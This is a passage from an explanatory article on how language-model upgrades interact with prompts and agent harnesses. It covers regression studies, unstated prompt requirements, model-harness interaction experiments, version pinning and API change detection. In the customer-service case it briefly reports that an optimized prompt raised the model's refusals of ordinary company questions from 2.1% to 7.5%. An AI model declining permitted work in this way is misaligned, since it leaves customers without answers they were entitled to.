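Random variation is unlikely to explain these differences. The models ran at temperature zero, and when the researchers repeated the Gemini tests three times, the scores had a standard deviation of less than 0.1 points. They did not repeat the tests for the other families. The oldest model in each family wrote EXAM's questions, and the researchers reused them for its successors, so a newer model might have done better with questions of its own.

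The reasons for the flips also differed between the prompts. Gemini 3.8 Flash classified each flip in the Gemini Flash family by comparing the old and new models' reasoning. Under UMBRELA, 31.3% of the flips came from giving one detail too much weight, compared with 1.1% under EXAM. Under EXAM, 33.3% came from grading slightly relevant passages as irrelevant, compared with 0.8% under UMBRELA. The researchers checked only 50 of these classifications by hand.

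Reverting to an older model also breaks some items. Moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 turned 6.7% of UMBRELA's judgments from right to wrong. Reverting to Llama 3 would correct those judgments but make another 21.8% wrong.

### Requirements the prompt doesn't mention

A model update can break a prompt that nobody has edited, because every prompt relies partly on the model's default behavior. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) collected 20 requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Each prompt stated only ten of its task's requirements, but the researchers checked the answers against all 20. In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time.

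These defaults were less stable than stated instructions. The researchers tested updates among three versions of GPT-4o and among three versions of Llama 3, all since superseded. Performance on a requirement fell in 22.9% of cases. It fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of the requirements that the prompt left out, almost twice the rate for stated ones. For example, when the prompt didn't ask for answers that were easy to skim, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely to produce them than the May version.

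A harmless prompt edit can become harmful when the model changes. Suppose a prompt asks for answers that are easy to skim, but the current model would write them that way anyway. An engineer tests the prompt without this line, finds no effect, and deletes it. Months later the operator installs a new model and the answers become dense. The new model seems to be the cause because the answers changed when it was installed, but restoring the line might fix the problem without giving up the new model.

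Stating every requirement isn't a reliable remedy. Yang and colleagues found that adding more requirements to a prompt could reduce accuracy on the stated ones by 19%. They had more success with a method that searched for the requirements worth stating and left out those the model already met.

Operators also cannot easily predict which items an update will break. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* compared several warning signs across five updates of small open models, and none was best throughout. The new model's confidence was the best predictor on multiple-choice questions, while changes in token probabilities helped more often on difficult math and code. Sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model produced a clear net gain, of 1.8 points, in only one of the three cases discussed. Gains were limited because the old model got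 some items wrong that the new one would have got right. The study did not test prompt changes, which would make prediction even harder.

### How large interactions are in agents

In an agent, the model can interact with any part of the harness, not only the prompt. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, ran five open models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, such as calculating risk scores and handling insurance denials in a browser. They describe each average score as

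y = μ + α + β + γ + ε

- μ is the average over all models and harnesses.
- α is how far the model's own average lies above or below μ.
- β is the same for the harness.
- γ is the interaction, the part of a particular pair's score that μ, α and β do not explain.
- ε is the difference between one run and that pair's average.

In the invented two-by-two example, μ is 88.5, α for the new model is −0.5 and β for the new prompt is −2.5. These add up to a predicted score of 85.5 for the upgraded system, but the actual score is 84, so the interaction γ is −1.5. This is a quarter of the −6 calculated earlier because the formula spreads the interaction over all four combinations. Dividing the square of each effect by the sum of the three squares gives its share of the variation: 71% for the prompt, 3% for the model and 26% for the interaction.

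Averaged over four kinds of medical task, the model explained 58% of the variation, the harness 12%, the interaction between the two 12%, and differences between repeated runs 18%. The interaction means that the effect of changing the harness depended on the model. On browser tasks, for example, switching from the Codex harness to Claude Code raised Qwen3.6's success rate from 42% to 47% and GPT-OSS-120B's from 0% to 26%. No harness was best for every model, although most of the leads were small enough to be chance.

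The effect of a single component also depended on the model. Wang and colleagues built a simpler harness in which they could switch off one component at a time. Without its planning tool, GPT-OSS-120B's success rate on browser tasks fell from 18% to about zero, while Qwen3.6 stayed at 44%. An engineer who tested only Qwen3.6 would have concluded that the tool was safe to remove. Some edits carry over better between models. The harness that AHE developed with GPT-5.4 also helped several other models.

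*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) tested the interaction between model and scaffold on GAIA, a benchmark of questions for general assistants, and found it statistically significant in every version of the analysis. The largest gap between scaffolds, 28 points, was for Opus, the most capable Anthropic model in the test, contrary to the paper's prediction that weaker models would depend more on their scaffold. It is therefore risky to assume that a stronger model will be less sensitive to its scaffold.

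*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) analyzed 60,112 safety results and classed the interaction between model and scaffold as negligible, at 0.5% of the variance. This is compatible with the findings above because the 0.5% is a share of the variance in individual pass-or-fail results, most of which comes from other sources, such as differences between questions. Wang and colleagues first averaged the results over many tasks, which removes much of that variance. Measured on individual results, the six-point interaction in the invented example would explain only about 0.2%. Effects can also be large in particular cases even when the overall percentage is small. In the same study, changing the scaffold moved DeepSeek's result on one benchmark by as much as 47.5 points.

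There is better evidence that components of a harness sometimes act independently. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) ran all 32 combinations of five components with an 8-billion-weight model. A formula that added up the separate effects predicted combinations left out of the fitting better than one that also included interactions between pairs. The more complex formula had to estimate 16 numbers from 32 scores, so it could have missed moderate interactions. The analysis also used only one model, so it doesn't show how the components would behave after a model update.

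### When the old prompt still works

Verint, which makes customer service software, had to replace Claude 3 Haiku in a product that handles 5.3 million chats a month. Its developers kept the old prompt while they compared replacements (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026, *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*). Two GPT-OSS models could not reliably produce the required output format, and Qwen3-32B did so only after the developers added examples to its prompt. But several other models were more accurate than Claude 3 Haiku, even though the prompt had been written for Haiku.

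The developers then tried five adapted prompts on one of the replacements, Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. None clearly improved results on both test sets. A prompt written by an automatic optimizer gained 8.0 points on the company's own questions but lost 0.5 on a public test. With that prompt, the model also declined to answer 7.5% of the company's questions, up from 2.1%. The tests were small, with margins of error of several points, so they could have missed a modest benefit from adapting the prompt.

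It is therefore worth testing the old prompt on the new model before rewriting anything. This may avoid a rewrite, which Ueno, Kogo and colleagues (2025), in *GenAIOps for GenAI Model-Agility*, expected to take as much effort as developing the original prompts, though they did not measure this. The test also covers one of the two mixed combinations of prompt and model, so the operator can tell if a later rewrite makes things worse.

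In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) separated the effect of a newer image model from the effect of changes in users' prompts. They asked 1,893 people to reproduce a target image in at least ten attempts, and people using DALL-E 3 got closer than those using DALL-E 2. Running the DALL-E 2 users' prompts on DALL-E 3 produced 51% of the improvement, so the researchers attributed the other 49% to the different prompts people wrote for the newer model.

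These shares come from changing the model first. Changing the prompts first, by running DALL-E 3 users' prompts on DALL-E 2, could give a different split, as reversing the order did in the invented example. For a third group, GPT-4 rewrote each prompt out of the user's sight before DALL-E 3 received it, which removed 58% of the newer model's advantage. Those users could not have found the cause by comparing the prompts they had typed.

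### HarnessForge: training the model and harness as a pair

Separating the two effects is harder when developers train a model to suit its harness. *HarnessForge* (Chen, Lv et al., 2026) does this in three rounds. In each round, GPT-5.5 examines failed attempts and edits the harness's planning, tools or memory. The system keeps the most successful harnesses and trains a LoRA adapter on the successful attempts made with each one. It merges the previous round's adapter into the model before training the next. Each adapter therefore learns from behavior that the edited harness helped produce.

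The researchers then swapped harnesses and adapted models between rounds. The table shows success rates for Qwen3-4B on API-Bank, a test of tool use.

| Harness | Model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 69.3% |
| Final | Earlier versions, average | 71.9% |
| Earlier versions, average | Final | 71.1% |
| Final | Final | 77.2% |

The complete pair scored 7.9 points higher than the original. Reverting either part to an earlier version lost five or six of those points on average. If we use those two averages in place of scores for the mixed combinations, the interaction is +3.5 points. This is weak evidence of an interaction, because the percentages are consistent with a test of 114 tasks, where 3.5 points is four tasks.

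An experiment on ToolHop, another tool-use test, seems to show the opposite. The original system scored 41.0%. Training only the model raised this to 46.7%, editing only the harness raised it to 50.3%, and doing both raised it to 52.8%. The interaction is −3.2 points, so the gains partly overlap. The results probably differ because a model trained alone adapts to the original harness, while a model taken from the final pair and put back into the original harness has adapted to the final one.

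The swaps are the relevant test for rollback, because a revert combines parts that already exist. Their results suggest that an operator should save each harness with the model trained for it and restore the two together. Neither experiment is quite enough for attribution, because finding out what the final model would have learned without the harness edits requires training another model. Chen and colleagues tested only two small models, and larger ones may adapt to an unfamiliar harness more easily.

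### Retired models and version names that move

Once a provider shuts down the old model, an operator can no longer run half of the factorial design. Casey and colleagues report that their company loses a model this way roughly every 12 months. An operator can prepare by running the new prompt on the old model before the shutdown date and saving the answers from all four combinations. The saved answers help little if a regression later appears on a kind of question that nobody included. Operators of open models can avoid the problem by keeping the old checkpoint, which any adapter trained on it needs anyway.

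A model can also change while its name stays the same. Many providers offer a general name, which they can redirect to a newer model at any time, and dated names for particular versions, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06. *Version pinning* means requesting a dated name, which keeps the provider's routine upgrades from coinciding with the operator's prompt edits. The provider can still retire a pinned model, and faults in the serving software, like those at Anthropic in 2025, can still affect it. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* points out that customers also have no practical way to confirm that a pinned name still leads to the same model.

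Statistical tests can partly fill this gap. The log-probability method can detect a change as small as a single step of fine-tuning, but only some providers return the probabilities it needs. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* introduces B3IT, which needs only the model's answers. It searches for inputs on which the model is almost evenly split between two tokens, because a tiny change in the model can noticeably shift the balance between them.

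Such inputs help because the same change in odds shifts their answers more. Suppose an update multiplies the odds of "yes" by 1.5. The share of "yes" answers rises from 50% to 60% on an evenly balanced question, but only from 99% to 99.3% on a question where the model almost always says "yes". By the sample-size formula used earlier, detecting the shift takes about 380 answers from each version on the balanced question and nearly 12,000 on the other. In the researchers' tests, B3IT cost about a thirtieth as much as the next-best method that also uses only answers.

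If a model's weights are public, customers can compare the hosted version with an authentic copy on their own machine. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for this that can detect fine-tuning, lower-precision weights or a different model. The test avoids unusual patterns of requests, so a dishonest provider cannot easily recognize its requests and send them to the real model.

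In a factorial design, these tests can check whether "old model" still refers to the same model in every run. If it doesn't, the operator should not compare new results with scores saved months earlier.

### The cost of running every combination

The number of combinations grows quickly with each further change, as with OpenAI's training adjustments. Wang and colleagues needed 8,025 runs to test 25 model-harness pairs, with three runs per task and a one-hour limit on each run. Upgrading one prompt and one model takes far fewer runs, because the operator usually already has results for the old and new systems and needs to test only the two mixed combinations.

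The number of tasks needed depends on what the operator wants to know. The table applies the earlier formula to the invented scores. It assumes the same false-alarm risk and power as before, and a separate sample of tasks for each combination of prompt and model.

| Question | Scores compared | Tasks per combination |
|---|---|---|
| Does reverting only the prompt help? | 92 and 84 | 255 |
| Did the upgrade make the system worse? | 90 and 84 | 490 |
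| Is there an interaction? | All four | 880 |
| Is reverting only the prompt better than reverting both? | 92 and 90 | 3,200 |

Running the same tasks in every combination of prompt and model reduces these sample sizes, as it did for a single prompt change. After a bad upgrade, the most urgent question is whether going back to the old prompt on the new model helps, and this also takes the fewest tasks to answer. An operator can test it with a few hundred tasks and restore the old prompt if the score recovers. Confirming that this beats a full rollback takes over ten times as many tasks, which may not be worth the money for a two-point difference.

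The operator of a product with many users can answer the harder questions during a gradual rollout by assigning the prompt and the model to users independently, as suggested for Claude Code's edits. This creates all four groups, and every user contributes to both comparisons. The operator has to keep the old model running throughout. Some users will also get a combination that nobody has tuned, so it makes sense to check the mixed combinations on a small test set first.
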